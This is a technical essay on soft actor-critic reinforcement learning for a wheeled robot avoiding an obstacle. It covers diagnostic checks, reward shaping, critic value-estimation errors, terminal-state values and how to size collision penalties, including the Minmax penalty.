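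A different kind of entropy bonus may reduce the conflict. Kim, Heo and Oh argue in *SafeTAC* that SAC's bonus makes an agent sample needless actions, some of which lead to situations it can't reverse. They used Tsallis entropy, a more general measure under which the optimal policy can leave such actions out. In a simulation of the wheeled robot Jackal, a moderate setting of this measure cut the average rate of constraint violations from 0.066 to 0.022 compared with SAC's entropy. It also raised their score, the return divided by one plus the number of violations, from 4.49 to 8.22. The change made little difference in three other tasks, so the choice of entropy is probably not the first thing to adjust.

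### Checks on the training run

The most direct check is to count the goal transitions that enter the buffer, for example in every 100,000 steps. The designer can get a baseline by letting the robot steer at random for a few hundred episodes. By the estimate above, a random robot in the obstacle task should reach the goal in between 2% and 10% of those episodes. If the rate falls below the baseline after training begins, the agent has learned to stay away from the goal. If it stays near the baseline, the agent has learned nothing about the goal, and either scarce data or faulty critics could be the reason. If thousands of goal transitions enter the buffer and the agent still doesn't head for the goal, exploration is not the problem and the designer should examine the critics.

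The agent may reach the goal too rarely for the count to show a trend. The closest distance to the goal in each episode, plotted over all of training, gives an earlier signal. Plotting layouts with a clear line to the goal separately from those with the obstacle in between shows how far the avoidance extends. If the distance grows only in the blocked layouts, the agent is too cautious about the obstacle itself, but if it grows in both, the agent is also avoiding safe areas.

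Next, the designer can start test episodes close to the goal, say 0.4, 0.7 and 1 metre away, with the obstacle well to one side. The robot should face the goal, because its turning circle is too wide to reach a nearby goal beside it. If the agent drives in from 0.4 metres but turns away at 1 metre, it has learned the goal's value only for positions close to it. If it turns away even at 0.4 metres, it has either never learned that value or lost it. The designer can then train again with a fifth of the episodes starting near the goal. If the success rate from ordinary starts rises, the original training had too little data from near the goal.

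The temperature α belongs in the same log, because it determines how strongly the actor responds to small differences in value. Fifty steps from the goal, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by about 0.06. SAC's target policy then gives the better action 1.35 times the density of the wasteful one at α = 0.2, and about 420 times at α = 0.01. A penalty of 10 outweighs the randomness at either temperature, so an agent at α = 0.2 can respond sharply to the obstacle and hardly at all to the goal.

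If the temperature α is fixed, a second run at a tenth of its value shows whether this is the cause. With automatic tuning, an α near zero suggests instead that the critics' estimates barely differ between actions in most states, since the tuning had to lower α that far to reach the target entropy. Lowering α by hand won't help then, because the critics provide almost no gradient for improving the actor.

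### Supplying goal experience

If the checks show that the buffer lacks goal data, the designer can add some. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC to drive a car-like robot out of narrow dead ends. Their program can load stored driving data and run 100 rounds of training on it before the robot starts to drive. The policy escaped from a larger share of the dead ends than the classical planners in the comparison. The training also used movement rewards and progressed from easy to hard layouts, so the result doesn't show how much the stored data contributed.

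A thousand successful drives contain only a thousand goal transitions. Once a million-transition buffer is full, sampling from it yields about one of these for every four batches, and new experience will eventually overwrite them all. Keeping the drives in a separate store and drawing a fixed share of each batch from it avoids both problems. The drives should include some close passes and mistakes, because careful demonstrations, like training under a constant filter, give the critics no data on collisions.

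Starting some training episodes near the goal requires a simulator that can place the robot anywhere, but no demonstrations. The agent may then learn only the last stretch of the route, so the designer should move the starting points farther from the goal as the success rate improves.

### Rewarding progress and movement

A dense progress reward gives the agent credit at every step for getting closer to the goal, so it can learn which way to go long before it first arrives. A simple form is k(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ), where d is the distance to the goal and k scales the reward. Over an episode, these rewards add up to k times the difference between the starting and final distances, so driving in circles earns no net reward.

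Small changes to the formula can undo this property. Hao used a term that rewards getting closer without penalizing moving away. On its own, this term would reward an agent for going back and forth, but Hao's reward also subtracts the distance to the goal at every step, which counteracts this. *GLST* (2026) rewards the robot only for getting closer to the goal than ever before. This removes the reward for going back and forth, but the robot may still collect nearby progress rewards when its sensors already suggest that it is heading the wrong way. Any reward based on straight-line distance has this weakness, since the straight line may run through a wall.

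If the reward is negative at most steps and collisions end the episode, the agent may also learn to crash, because crashing stops the negative rewards. *Imagined Potential Games* reports that agents did this when the collision penalty was too small. To prevent it, the paper gave agents a minimum reward of 0.01 for every step they survived. Something similar may have happened in Hao's preliminary runs, where collisions ended the episode and agents without an extra reward for keeping their distance reached a 100% collision rate during training. Hao then let episodes continue after a collision.

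An agent may stop moving even when it is rewarded for progress. The pedestrians in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' study had a progress reward and still froze. Kim and colleagues also rewarded progress, and one of the methods they tested was a SAC-based method that adjusts its penalty weight during training. In one navigation task this method scored −0.2, while the others scored between 8 and 13. On a real robot it committed no violations but collected a total reward of 1.9, compared with 21.4 for SafeTAC. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a penalty weight that had grown too large. The penalty would also outweigh the progress reward in the obstacle task. At a reward of 1 per metre, the wheeled robot would earn 0.02 per step, and a single step of contact would cancel 500 steps of progress. A designer in this position has to reduce or delay the penalty.

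Some designers reward movement directly. Xiong and colleagues added the robot's speed and turning rate to the reward to discourage freezing, plus a term for moving towards the exit. As printed, their formula gives up to 4.6 per step for rocking back and forth with the wheels fully turned, but only 2 for driving straight at the exit. Over a 500-step episode, rocking would collect about 2,300, compared with 500 for reaching the goal. Their robot still learned to escape, but anyone who copies such a reward should first calculate the total for a hand-written rocking policy.

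*PRIMAL* (2018), which trained many agents to find paths through a grid, avoids this trap by penalizing agents for standing still away from the goal. The penalty is 0.5 per step, slightly more than for moving, and resting on the goal has no penalty. Pacing back and forth is therefore penalized slightly less than standing still, but more than resting on the goal. None of these terms would help the wheeled robot in the obstacle task, because it already moves at a constant speed and a bonus for turning would reward it for circling.

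## Checking whether the critic's value estimates are at fault

If the buffer holds plenty of goal data but the agent still doesn't head for the goal, the critics' value estimates may be the cause. A large penalty can distort these estimates in several ways, some of which follow directly from the update rule and some of which are still conjecture.

### How far the values can fall

A terminal penalty of 10 gives the critics a fixed target of −10, because the episode ends at the collision. With a continuing penalty, each target is −10 plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the policy never leaves the obstacle, the estimate settles only at −1,000, the solution of Q = −10 + 0.99Q. The wheeled robot can get stuck this way by circling inside the obstacle.

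The estimate falls slowly because the target critics move only 0.5% of the way toward the current critics at each update. Even if the current critics fit their targets exactly, the estimate takes about 20,000 updates to reach −632 and 60,000 to reach −950, and the targets for these states keep changing throughout.

The value of −1,000 is derived, and it is correct for a robot that stays in the obstacle. But the same networks must also represent a goal worth 10, about 1% of the range. Kleuker and colleagues point out that SAC's policy depends only on differences in value between actions, which a network may fail to resolve when the values themselves are much larger. Fifty steps from the goal, a useful step and a wasted one differ in value by about 0.06.

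Kleuker and colleagues tested an obvious fix, training critics to learn these differences directly. Across fourteen tasks, such critics improved neither return nor robustness to training settings. None of the tasks combined obstacles with a large collision penalty, so the fix might still help on such tasks, but the result gives little reason to try it first.

The claim by Guerrier and colleagues that accumulated negative values caused SAC's failure in the obstacle task remains a conjecture.

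### Large errors and shared weights

Each critic minimises a squared error, so one transition contributes a gradient of 2(Q − y)∇Q, where ∇Q is the slope of the estimate with respect to the network's weights. An error 100 times larger gives a gradient 100 times larger, and all transitions update the same weights.

Suppose that two of the 256 transitions in a batch are collisions with an error of 10 each, and the other 254 have an error of 0.1 each. If the slopes are similar in size, the two collisions supply 44% of the total gradient magnitude. With errors of 100, which a continuing penalty can easily produce, they supply 89%. A goal transition also starts with an error of 10, so a single collision outweighs it under a continuing penalty but not under a terminal penalty of 10.

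Adam, the optimiser usually used with SAC, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a huge gradient doesn't cause an equally huge step. But with Adam's default settings, one gradient 100 times the usual size also cuts the steps from the ordinary gradients that follow to about 30% of their normal length, and this effect takes a few thousand updates to fade.

The derivation shows that penalties can dominate the gradient, but not that they do lasting harm. The critics' errors on penalized states shrink once the critics have fitted the penalties. These errors stay large for longer where the targets are still falling, and at the edge of the obstacle, where a small change in steering determines whether the agent misses the obstacle or takes a long path through it.

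Thomas and colleagues measured a related effect in an agent that combines SAC with a learned model of the environment. Larger penalties reduced safety violations but slowed learning of the task reward. They attribute the slower learning to more conservative exploration, but their experiment doesn't show whether interference in the critic also contributed.

### Sharp drops and safe neighbours

At the near edge of the obstacle, the correct value falls from positive to around −331 within a short distance. A neural network with limited data tends to smooth out this drop, so it underestimates the value of safe positions just outside the obstacle. Bootstrapping can then spread this error to positions farther away.

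In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) call this leakage propagation. They simulated an agent that moved at random through rooms with walls and rewarding areas, and trained networks to predict its return. Networks that learned from complete measured returns made errors mainly along the walls. With bootstrapping, the errors spread far into the rooms. In a map with two separate rooms, the networks overestimated the room without a reward and seemed to underestimate the room with one.

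They also derived the effect for a simple chain of states. The agent steps away from a wall with probability p and towards it with probability q = 1 − p. All true values are zero, but the network is wrong by an amount e at the wall itself. Training then settles on an error of e·ρˢ at a distance of s steps, where

ρ = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ).

With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, ρ is about 0.956, so 64% of the error remains ten steps from the wall. With γ = 0.9, about 5% remains. Negative errors shrink at the same rate. If the critics' estimate for a state beside the obstacle were 50 too low, the estimate for a state ten steps away would be about 32 too low at γ = 0.99, which is more than three times the goal reward.

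That figure is probably pessimistic for the wheeled robot. The agent in the chain keeps drifting back to the wall, whereas when the robot drives away from the obstacle, its critic soon bootstraps from unaffected states. SAC's actor also avoids actions with low estimates, which limits the spread. The leakage should be worst on routes that have to pass close to the obstacle. Penedones and colleagues tested walls and positive rewards, so the effect of a penalty in SAC is an extrapolation from their result.

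### Taking the lower of two estimates

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, show that taking the lower of two estimates amounts to subtracting half the gap between them from their average:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

SAC uses the lower of its two critics' estimates, which makes little difference where the critics agree. Suppose one critic estimates a value of 5 beside the obstacle and the other estimates −45, because the two networks smooth the sharp drop in value differently. The average is −20, but SAC uses −45. This follows exactly from SAC's formula, but the claim that critics disagree more near a penalty is a plausible conjecture.

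Low value estimates can also keep an agent from exploring enough to correct them. Ciosek and colleagues describe a case, which they call pessimistic underexploration, where the lower estimate has a false peak at some action. The actor concentrates on that peak and rarely tries actions far from it, whose results would correct the critics. The entropy bonus keeps the policy from collapsing completely, but they think it doesn't provide enough exploration around a false peak.

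"Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic" gives only weak direct evidence that the critic's value estimates are at fault. It plots SAC's lower estimate in six states of a simulated four-legged robot, and in one plot a narrow policy is centered on a peak in the estimate. Without the true values, the plot can't show that the peak is false. The paper's stronger evidence comes from a modified algorithm that explores with an optimistic estimate but still trains on the lower one. On a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,033, against 4,586 for SAC. Replacing the optimistic estimate with the lower one reduced performance on the humanoid but made little or no difference on other tasks.

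The tuned version of this algorithm trained its actor on an even more pessimistic estimate than SAC's, so the improvement came from exploring differently and doesn't show that SAC should drop the minimum. Later, *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics* (2021) used two actors, which visited the better gold mine in a toy task more often, but that comparison had only one critic, so it did not test the minimum. The algorithm in *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) lets the designer set how pessimistic the actor and the critics are separately.

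In a case closer to the problem of penalties, Thomas and colleagues' theory required using the worst prediction among several learned models of the environment, but averaging the targets worked better in practice. They suggest that the worst case was too conservative and harmed exploration. Optimistic exploration is risky near an obstacle because it favours actions with uncertain values, some of which end in collisions, so it belongs in a simulator.

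### What PPO shares with SAC

On-policy agents such as PPO train a value network, usually on squared errors, so large penalties and sharp drops in value affect them too. Penedones and colleagues used on-policy data.

Many on-policy programs normalise returns by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that, with this normalisation, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or shifting them does not affect a standard policy gradient. As noted earlier, SAC lacks this property.

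Normalisation doesn't help when only the penalty is large. The half-trained agent from earlier reaches the goal in 30% of episodes, crosses the obstacle in 5% with a penalty of 400 each time, and scores zero in the rest. The standard deviation of its returns is about 88, so reaching the goal is only 0.11 standard deviations better than doing nothing. If the crossings scored zero, the difference would be 2.2 standard deviations.

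SAC is more vulnerable than PPO to errors in the value estimates because its actor follows the gradient of the critics' estimates. PPO compares rewards from recent episodes with the value network's prediction, so measured rewards can partly correct a bad estimate. SAC also keeps sampling old collisions, which are still valid training data but take up space in the batches long after the actor has stopped driving where they happened.

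Some remedies make old data a source of bias. A multi-step target, for example, sums several stored rewards before it bootstraps, so it relies less on the critics' own estimates. Kleuker and colleagues found that these targets improved SAC, most clearly in continuous control, even when they came from old trajectories without any correction. In an obstacle task, though, an old trajectory may continue into a collision that the current actor would avoid, and a multi-step target would then lower the value estimates of the safe states before the collision. Using short segments and recent data would reduce this risk.

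The size of the buffer also affects learning. In *FlashSAC*, which trains large networks on data from 1,024 parallel simulations, performance improved as the buffer grew to 10 million transitions. A buffer of 50 million slowed learning because the program drew recent samples less often.

### Testing the critics

The simplest check is to evaluate the critics on goal transitions from the buffer, where the target is exactly 10. If they return values close to 10, they have learned the goal reward. If they return 2 after training on thousands of these transitions, they are failing to fit the target.

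For states further from the goal, the designer can compare the estimates with measured returns. To measure a return, the designer starts the simulator from a stored state, takes the stored action and then follows the current policy with its usual randomness. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards and entropy bonuses, excluding the bonus for the stored action. In open ground, averaging a few dozen runs per state should expose errors as large as the goal reward. Near the obstacle, where one rare crossing changes the average a lot, it may take several hundred runs.

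The critics estimate the return of the current policy, so a low estimate can be correct. If that policy turns away from the goal, low values near the goal are accurate, and the problem is in the policy or its exploration. The critics are at fault if their estimates are well below the measured returns, or if they rank turning away from the goal above turning towards it when the measured returns are in the opposite order.

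To find out whether the penalty causes the error, the designer can freeze the buffer and the actor, then train two new pairs of critics on the same data, one with the stored rewards and the other with the collision penalties set to zero. The comparison should cover only states from which the frozen actor never collides in simulation, because both pairs should give the same values there. If the pair trained with penalties gives lower values, the penalties have distorted the estimates. Exploration can't explain the difference, because both pairs learned from the same data. Repeating the training from several random initializations will show how much the estimates vary by chance.

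Two further measurements help identify the mechanism:

- **Gradient share.** The program computes the critics' gradient separately for collision transitions and for all the others, and logs the size of each. If collisions make up 1% of a batch but most of the gradient, large errors are a likely cause. A high share early in training is normal. It is more worrying if it persists while the estimates at the goal stay wrong.
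- **Disagreement.** Half the gap between the critics, mapped over the arena, gives the amount that the minimum subtracts at each point. The designer can also rank the available actions by the critics' average instead of their minimum. If the best action changes in many states near the goal, pessimism is affecting the policy. Close agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since both critics train on the same targets and can share an error.

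### Rescaling the rewards

Dividing all rewards by a constant is the easiest response to large errors, but it also shrinks the goal reward. *FlashSAC* divides each reward by either the running standard deviation of the discounted return or the ratio of the largest return so far to the upper limit of the critic's range, whichever is larger.

Suppose the limit is 5 and the wheeled robot once gets stuck in the obstacle, with a discounted return of −1,000. The program then divides rewards by at least 200, so the goal is worth at most 0.05. With a terminal penalty of 10, the divisor could not exceed 10 and the goal would be worth at least 1.

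At a temperature of 0.2, a robot that steers uniformly at random collects about 0.34 more entropy bonus per step than one at the usual target entropy. One step's gain is more than the 0.05 for reaching the goal, so the robot has little incentive to pursue it. Dividing the rewards by 200 has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising the temperature from 0.2 to 40.

Automatic tuning can undo this by lowering the temperature. If the program adjusts the logarithm of the temperature with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003, a 200-fold reduction takes roughly 18,000 updates. A lower limit on the temperature may prevent the full reduction. A run that needed a temperature of 0.01 before rescaling needs 0.00005 afterwards, which is below the lower limit of 0.0001 that Freitag and colleagues used.

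*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in a different actor-critic algorithm. Without suitable normalisation, the best weight for balancing the actor's objective varied up to 100-fold between environments. Dividing the value term by the average gap between an action's value and the state's value let one weight work in all of them. In an obstacle task, a few very large gaps beside the obstacle could dominate that average, so this method could again shrink the value differences that guide the agent to the goal.

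PopArt, a common normalisation method, normalises the critic's targets using their running mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. In tests on small arcade games, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) found that PopArt's benefit depended on whether the rewards had grown or shrunk. Linear rescaling doesn't change the ratio between a penalty and the goal reward, so none of these methods can fix a reward range in which the goal takes up only 1%.

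### Other ways to represent value

A categorical critic divides the range of possible returns into bins and predicts a probability for each. It trains on cross-entropy loss, whose gradient at the network's output stays bounded however far the estimate is from the target. This removes the main source of gradient dominance. But if 101 bins cover −1,000 to 1,000, they are 20 apart, so the goal reward of 10 is smaller than the gap between neighbouring bins. The critic can still represent 10 by splitting the probability between two bins, but small errors in the probabilities then have a large effect on the estimate relative to the reward.

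*FlashSAC* found that training became more stable when it added a categorical critic and reward scaling together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Its tasks also had no comparable collision penalty.

The symlog function compresses large values instead:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|).

Symlog turns −1,000 into −6.9 and 10 into 2.4, so the penalty is about three times the size of the goal reward rather than 100 times. But a critic trained on squared errors of these compressed values can give too little weight to rare disasters. If an action leads to +10 in 95% of cases and −400 in 5%, its average value is −10.5. The average of the compressed values converts back to about +6.2, so the critic would assign a positive value to an action that loses reward on average. A categorical critic avoids this bias if its bins are spaced on the symlog scale but their original values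 are used for averaging. This still keeps the bins fine near zero.

Using separate critics for reward and cost addresses the interference more directly. One pair of critics learns the task reward, another pair learns the collision cost, and the actor maximises Q_reward − w·Q_cost, where w is the penalty weight. Collision costs then can't dominate the reward critics' gradients or affect their estimates. The designer can also change w without recomputing stored rewards. But the combined value still falls steeply at the obstacle, so an agent with too little goal experience may still avoid the area.

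Each pair can have its own discount factor. Thomas and colleagues compared their agent with several methods that estimate safety separately, and tuning selected discounts of 0.5 or 0.6 for those estimates. At 0.6, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 2.5, compared with 100 at 0.99. That horizon is too short for the wheeled robot. When it heads straight for the middle of the obstacle, it has to start turning about 22 centimetres, or 11 steps, before contact. Over 11 steps, a discount of 0.6 leaves 0.4% of the collision cost, while 0.9 leaves 31%.

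### Changing the value after a termination

Critics can also rate a failure too highly. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) examines the usual practice of setting the terminal value to zero, which makes an early crash attractive when ordinary rewards are negative.

SAC can create this bias even when the task gives no negative reward for ordinary steps. At a temperature of 0.2, a robot that circles forever accumulates about −20 in entropy bonuses, so a collision that ends the episode at −10 gives a higher return than circling.

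Kobayashi compared three rules for valuing terminal states in algorithms based on PPO and SAC, with 12 random seeds each. The first rule set the value to zero, the second ignored the termination and kept the critic's estimate, and the third, the new method, subtracted an extra amount from that estimate. The table gives average test returns for the SAC-based algorithm. For the negative-reward version of the double pendulum, Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward.

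| Value after termination | Double pendulum, positive rewards | Double pendulum, negative rewards | Cart-pole, rare reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8,662 | 36 | 60 |
| Critic's own estimate | 9,357 | 6,443 | 135 |
| Lowered estimate | 9,358 | 8,132 | 66 |

The drop from 8,662 to 36 shows how much a terminal value can matter. The PPO-based algorithm also failed on the negative-reward version when it used a terminal value of zero. The lowered estimate did not help with the rare reward, but results there varied so much between seeds that the ranking is uncertain.

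Kobayashi also trained a hanging robot with five actuated joints to swing, ending the episode if a motor drew too much current. All rewards were negative, so with a terminal value of zero, the robot learned to trigger the cut-off as fast as possible. With the critic's own estimate as the terminal value, the robot kept repeating the failure. Kobayashi ran three trials per method, and only the lowered estimate produced the intended swinging.

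This remedy could make the failure in the obstacle task worse. The formula partly treats the last reward as if it continued forever. With Kobayashi's default setting, γ = 0.99 and an estimate of 4.3 after the collision, it would lower the value of a terminal collision from −10 to about −129. At the goal, it would treat the single +10 as the first in an endless series of rewards that termination cuts off. If the estimate beyond the goal is 0, the value of reaching the goal would fall from 10 to about −150. Kobayashi suggests choosing which terminations the method applies to, and a designer with a one-off goal reward should exclude the goal.

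## Choosing the size of the penalty

A larger penalty makes an agent more reluctant to approach the goal and makes its critics harder to train, so a designer should use no more than the task requires. Theory gives a minimum penalty, below which the best policy may still include catastrophes. The largest penalty that still lets the agent learn the task depends on the learning algorithm and can only be found by experiment.

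### Deriving the minimum

The penalty has to outweigh any reward the agent collects on the way to a catastrophe, even though the penalty comes later and discounting shrinks it. Thomas and colleagues give a formula for a large enough penalty in environments without randomness. They treat a catastrophic state as permanent, so the agent stays there and receives a penalty of C at every step. The designer has to specify which states are catastrophic but not which are irrecoverable. Beyond that, the designer only needs to know a number H such that every irrecoverable state leads to a catastrophe within H steps, whatever the agent does.

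Suppose the agent can choose between a safe action and one that makes a catastrophe unavoidable. At best, the unsafe action brings the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and −C from then on. Its discounted return is then

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

After the safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. Even if it receives the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better whenever the first return is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

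C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The table shows this minimum for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. A terminal penalty must be γ/(1 − γ), or 99, times as large as C to have the same effect as a penalty of C at every later step.

| Longest delay H | Minimum C per step | Equivalent terminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 10.5 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 171 |
| 300 steps | 19.4 | 1,920 |
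| 500 steps | 151 | 15,000 |

The minimum penalty grows exponentially with the delay H, and a lower discount factor makes it grow faster. At γ = 0.9, a delay of 100 steps would require a penalty of about 37,600 per step. Even at γ = 0.99, a designer who assumes a delay of 10 steps when the true delay is 100 will set the penalty about 16 times too small.

Thomas and colleagues used H = 10 for all four of their simulated robots, after finding that it worked slightly better than H = 5. Their program recalculates C during training from the lowest and highest rewards so far.

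### Applying the formula to the wheeled robot

Applied literally, the formula gives a much larger penalty than the obstacle task needs. A robot that can no longer avoid the obstacle can delay contact by about 16 steps by turning as hard as possible. With H = 17 and rewards between 0 and 10, the minimum penalty is 1.9 per step, equivalent to a terminal penalty of 184. This is too large because the formula assumes that the robot could collect the goal reward of 10 at every step before the collision. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so a robot that is bound to collide collects nothing on the way. If collisions also end the episode, any positive penalty makes them worse than staying safe.

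In Guerrier and colleagues' task, the robot can drive through the obstacle and still reach the goal, so the penalty also has to outweigh what the robot gains by crossing. Their penalty of 10 per step is always enough, because a single step of contact cancels the whole goal reward. A much smaller penalty could also work. In the example from the first section, the detour lowers the discounted return by 0.58, and a penalty of about 0.64 for one step of contact would be enough to make the detour the better route. Plain SAC's failure in this task therefore can't be due to too small a penalty.

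### How the task reward changes the minimum

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for a single penalty on reaching a catastrophic state, again without randomness and with a limit on the delay. It shows that a finite threshold exists. With any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids catastrophe wherever this is possible and collects as much task reward as the best policy under an outright ban.

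The threshold depends heavily on the task reward. The paper shows this with a simplified satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts too far away. When the satellite earned a reward only for settling at the target altitude, any penalty above zero was enough. A reward for being near that altitude at any speed raised the threshold to 111, because it also rewarded a satellite that was moving too fast to avoid failure. A reward that instead penalised high speed and thrust raised the threshold to 136, because even safe behaviour lost reward. These thresholds are high partly because the discount factor was only 0.6, so a penalty nine steps away kept about 1% of its weight.

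The same two effects appear when a designer adds rewards to the obstacle task. A progress reward of 1 per metre also rewards the robot for driving at an obstacle that stands in front of the goal. The robot could collect at most 0.34 of this reward after a collision has become unavoidable, so a terminal penalty above about 0.4 would cancel the gain.

A time penalty of 0.1 per step has a larger effect. If the robot is beside the obstacle and needs 100 steps to reach the goal, even perfect driving has a discounted return of about −2.6. Crashing immediately would give a higher return unless the terminal penalty exceeded about 2.5.

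Massiani and colleagues also give the example of a robot on a shelf that earns reward while it falls and breaks when it lands. With a planning horizon of one second, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 for a one-second fall and 39 for a three-second fall. They conclude that if one irrecoverable state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For the wheeled robot, this would mean penalising entry into a margin around the obstacle. But the margin must leave a way through, or it could cause the kind of failure that Gadipudi and colleagues saw in their crowded crossing.

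### What the theorem does not guarantee

The result in *Safe Value Functions* concerns the optimal policy. It doesn't show that SAC or any other algorithm will find that policy.

Terminal penalties of 10 and 1,000 give the same optimal policy. But by the earlier break-even formula, an agent that still collides in 5% of its attempts gains by approaching the goal when the penalty is 10 and loses when it is 1,000.

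Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties may lead to poor exploration and make the problem ill-conditioned, so small numerical errors can have large effects. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when the controller is a neural network, because a network's estimates for safe and unsafe states are no longer independent. SAC's deliberate randomness also rules out an exact finite threshold.

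Randomness in the environment weakens the theory further. If a gust of wind can push the robot into the obstacle, safe actions sometimes incur the penalty too, and raising the penalty lowers the value of every action. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension for this case, in which an action is irrecoverable if it eventually leads to a catastrophe with probability at least p. They assume that such an action does so within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, their formula gives a usable penalty only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But they also state that q can't exceed p, so the two conditions can't both hold. The formula might still help in an environment with a clear gap between safe and dangerous actions, where q could be larger than p.

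A fixed penalty is also a poor way to allow a little risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent may take a risky action up to 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At 10, every policy has the same return, so the agent has no incentive to keep to the 10% limit. A designer who can accept some collisions should set an explicit limit on them, which usually means learning the penalty weight.

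### The Minmax penalty

Both formulas require the designer to know how long an inevitable catastrophe can take. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a penalty that the agent can estimate for itself. They consider tasks without discounting, in which every episode ends in either a goal or an unsafe terminal state. They define the reward for entering an unsafe state as

R_unsafe = min[r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D/K].

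The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability K measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Two policies can differ in their chance of finishing safely from the same state, and K is based on the state where that difference is largest. K is the smallest value of this largest difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the result the Minmax penalty and prove that any reward more negative than this makes the optimal policy as safe as possible.

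Their chain-walk example has four states. The goal is two steps from the start, an unsafe state is one step away, and each step has a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also has a reward of −1, the optimal policy goes straight there, because it loses 1 that way and would lose 2 by going to the goal. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the optimal policy goes to the goal. The formula gives the same threshold, with D = 2 and K = 1. When each move goes wrong with probability p, K falls to 1 − 2p for p below one half. At p = 0.4 and D = 2, the threshold would rise to 10.

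The Minmax penalty is large enough for the worst case in a given range of rewards, so a particular task may need a smaller one. *ROSARL* claims that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which is too strong. If an agent has a single choice between a goal worth 1 and an unsafe state, the formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent would choose the goal without any penalty.

### Tests of the Minmax penalty

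Calculating D and K would require knowledge of every policy, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty instead. It records the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty for entering an unsafe state.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first compared this learned penalty with fixed ones in a small grid world. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random move replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. They varied the reward for stepping into lava from −5 to 0, training for 10,000 episodes and averaging over 70 runs. Penalties near zero led to unsafe policies, while larger ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the moves more random.

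The agent in this test used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. Large penalties slowed its learning, so the slowdown can occur even without interference between the outputs of a neural network critic.

The next test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a goal among several hazards, and touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. The test compared TRPO with the learned penalty against plain TRPO (an on-policy algorithm related to PPO) and two methods that try to keep the number of violations below a limit. Across ten seeds, the three methods without the learned penalty had higher returns but took short, risky routes and often failed. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, and the robot still learned the task.

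In a simpler layout with one large hazard, random disturbances to the robot's actions had little effect on its returns or its failure rate. These results do not show how the method would work with SAC. The main comparison in the harder task also did not include a larger fixed penalty, so the improvement may come from the penalty's size rather than from learning it.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek et al., 2026) presents the same idea as a general rule, setting the penalty for an unsafe transition to the gap between the agent's highest and lowest estimated state values. The rule adds no settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper reports that it produced safe policies in high-dimensional continuous control tasks.

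### Can a learned penalty run away?

In these methods, the penalty and the value estimates depend on each other. *ROSARL* notes that, as a result, the penalty in a random environment slowly increases each time the agent enters an unsafe state by accident. A short calculation shows when this growth stops.

Suppose the highest state value is 10, and in the worst state the agent visits, the next step is catastrophic with probability q and the expected return is zero otherwise. With a penalty P, the value of that state is −qP, so the rule sets the next penalty to 10 + qP. If q is less than 1, repeating this leads to a penalty of 10/(1 − q), which is 20 for q = 0.5 and 100 for q = 0.9.

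If q is 1, the penalty grows without limit, increasing by 10 each time the value estimate reaches it. This doesn't happen in the grid world, because a square beside the lava always has a safe way out and a careful agent enters the lava only if it slips. The wheeled robot does enter states from which a collision is certain, so its penalty would keep growing until the robot stopped visiting those states.

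The replay buffer also affects how fast the penalty grows. Suppose the robot has 250 collisions from similar positions, and the critic fits the stored data before each new collision. If the program updates all stored collisions to the current penalty, the penalty reaches about 2,500. If each collision keeps the penalty it was stored with, the critic learns the average of the old penalties, and the latest penalty is only about 71. Keeping the old penalties would slow the feedback here, but it would also leave the critic with an outdated penalty.

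A continuing penalty would grow much faster. A robot about to cross the middle of the obstacle has a value of about −33P, so each round would multiply the penalty by roughly 33. Starting at 10, the penalty would pass 300,000 in three rounds. The 2023 method is restricted to terminal unsafe states, and a designer should not apply its rule to a continuing penalty.

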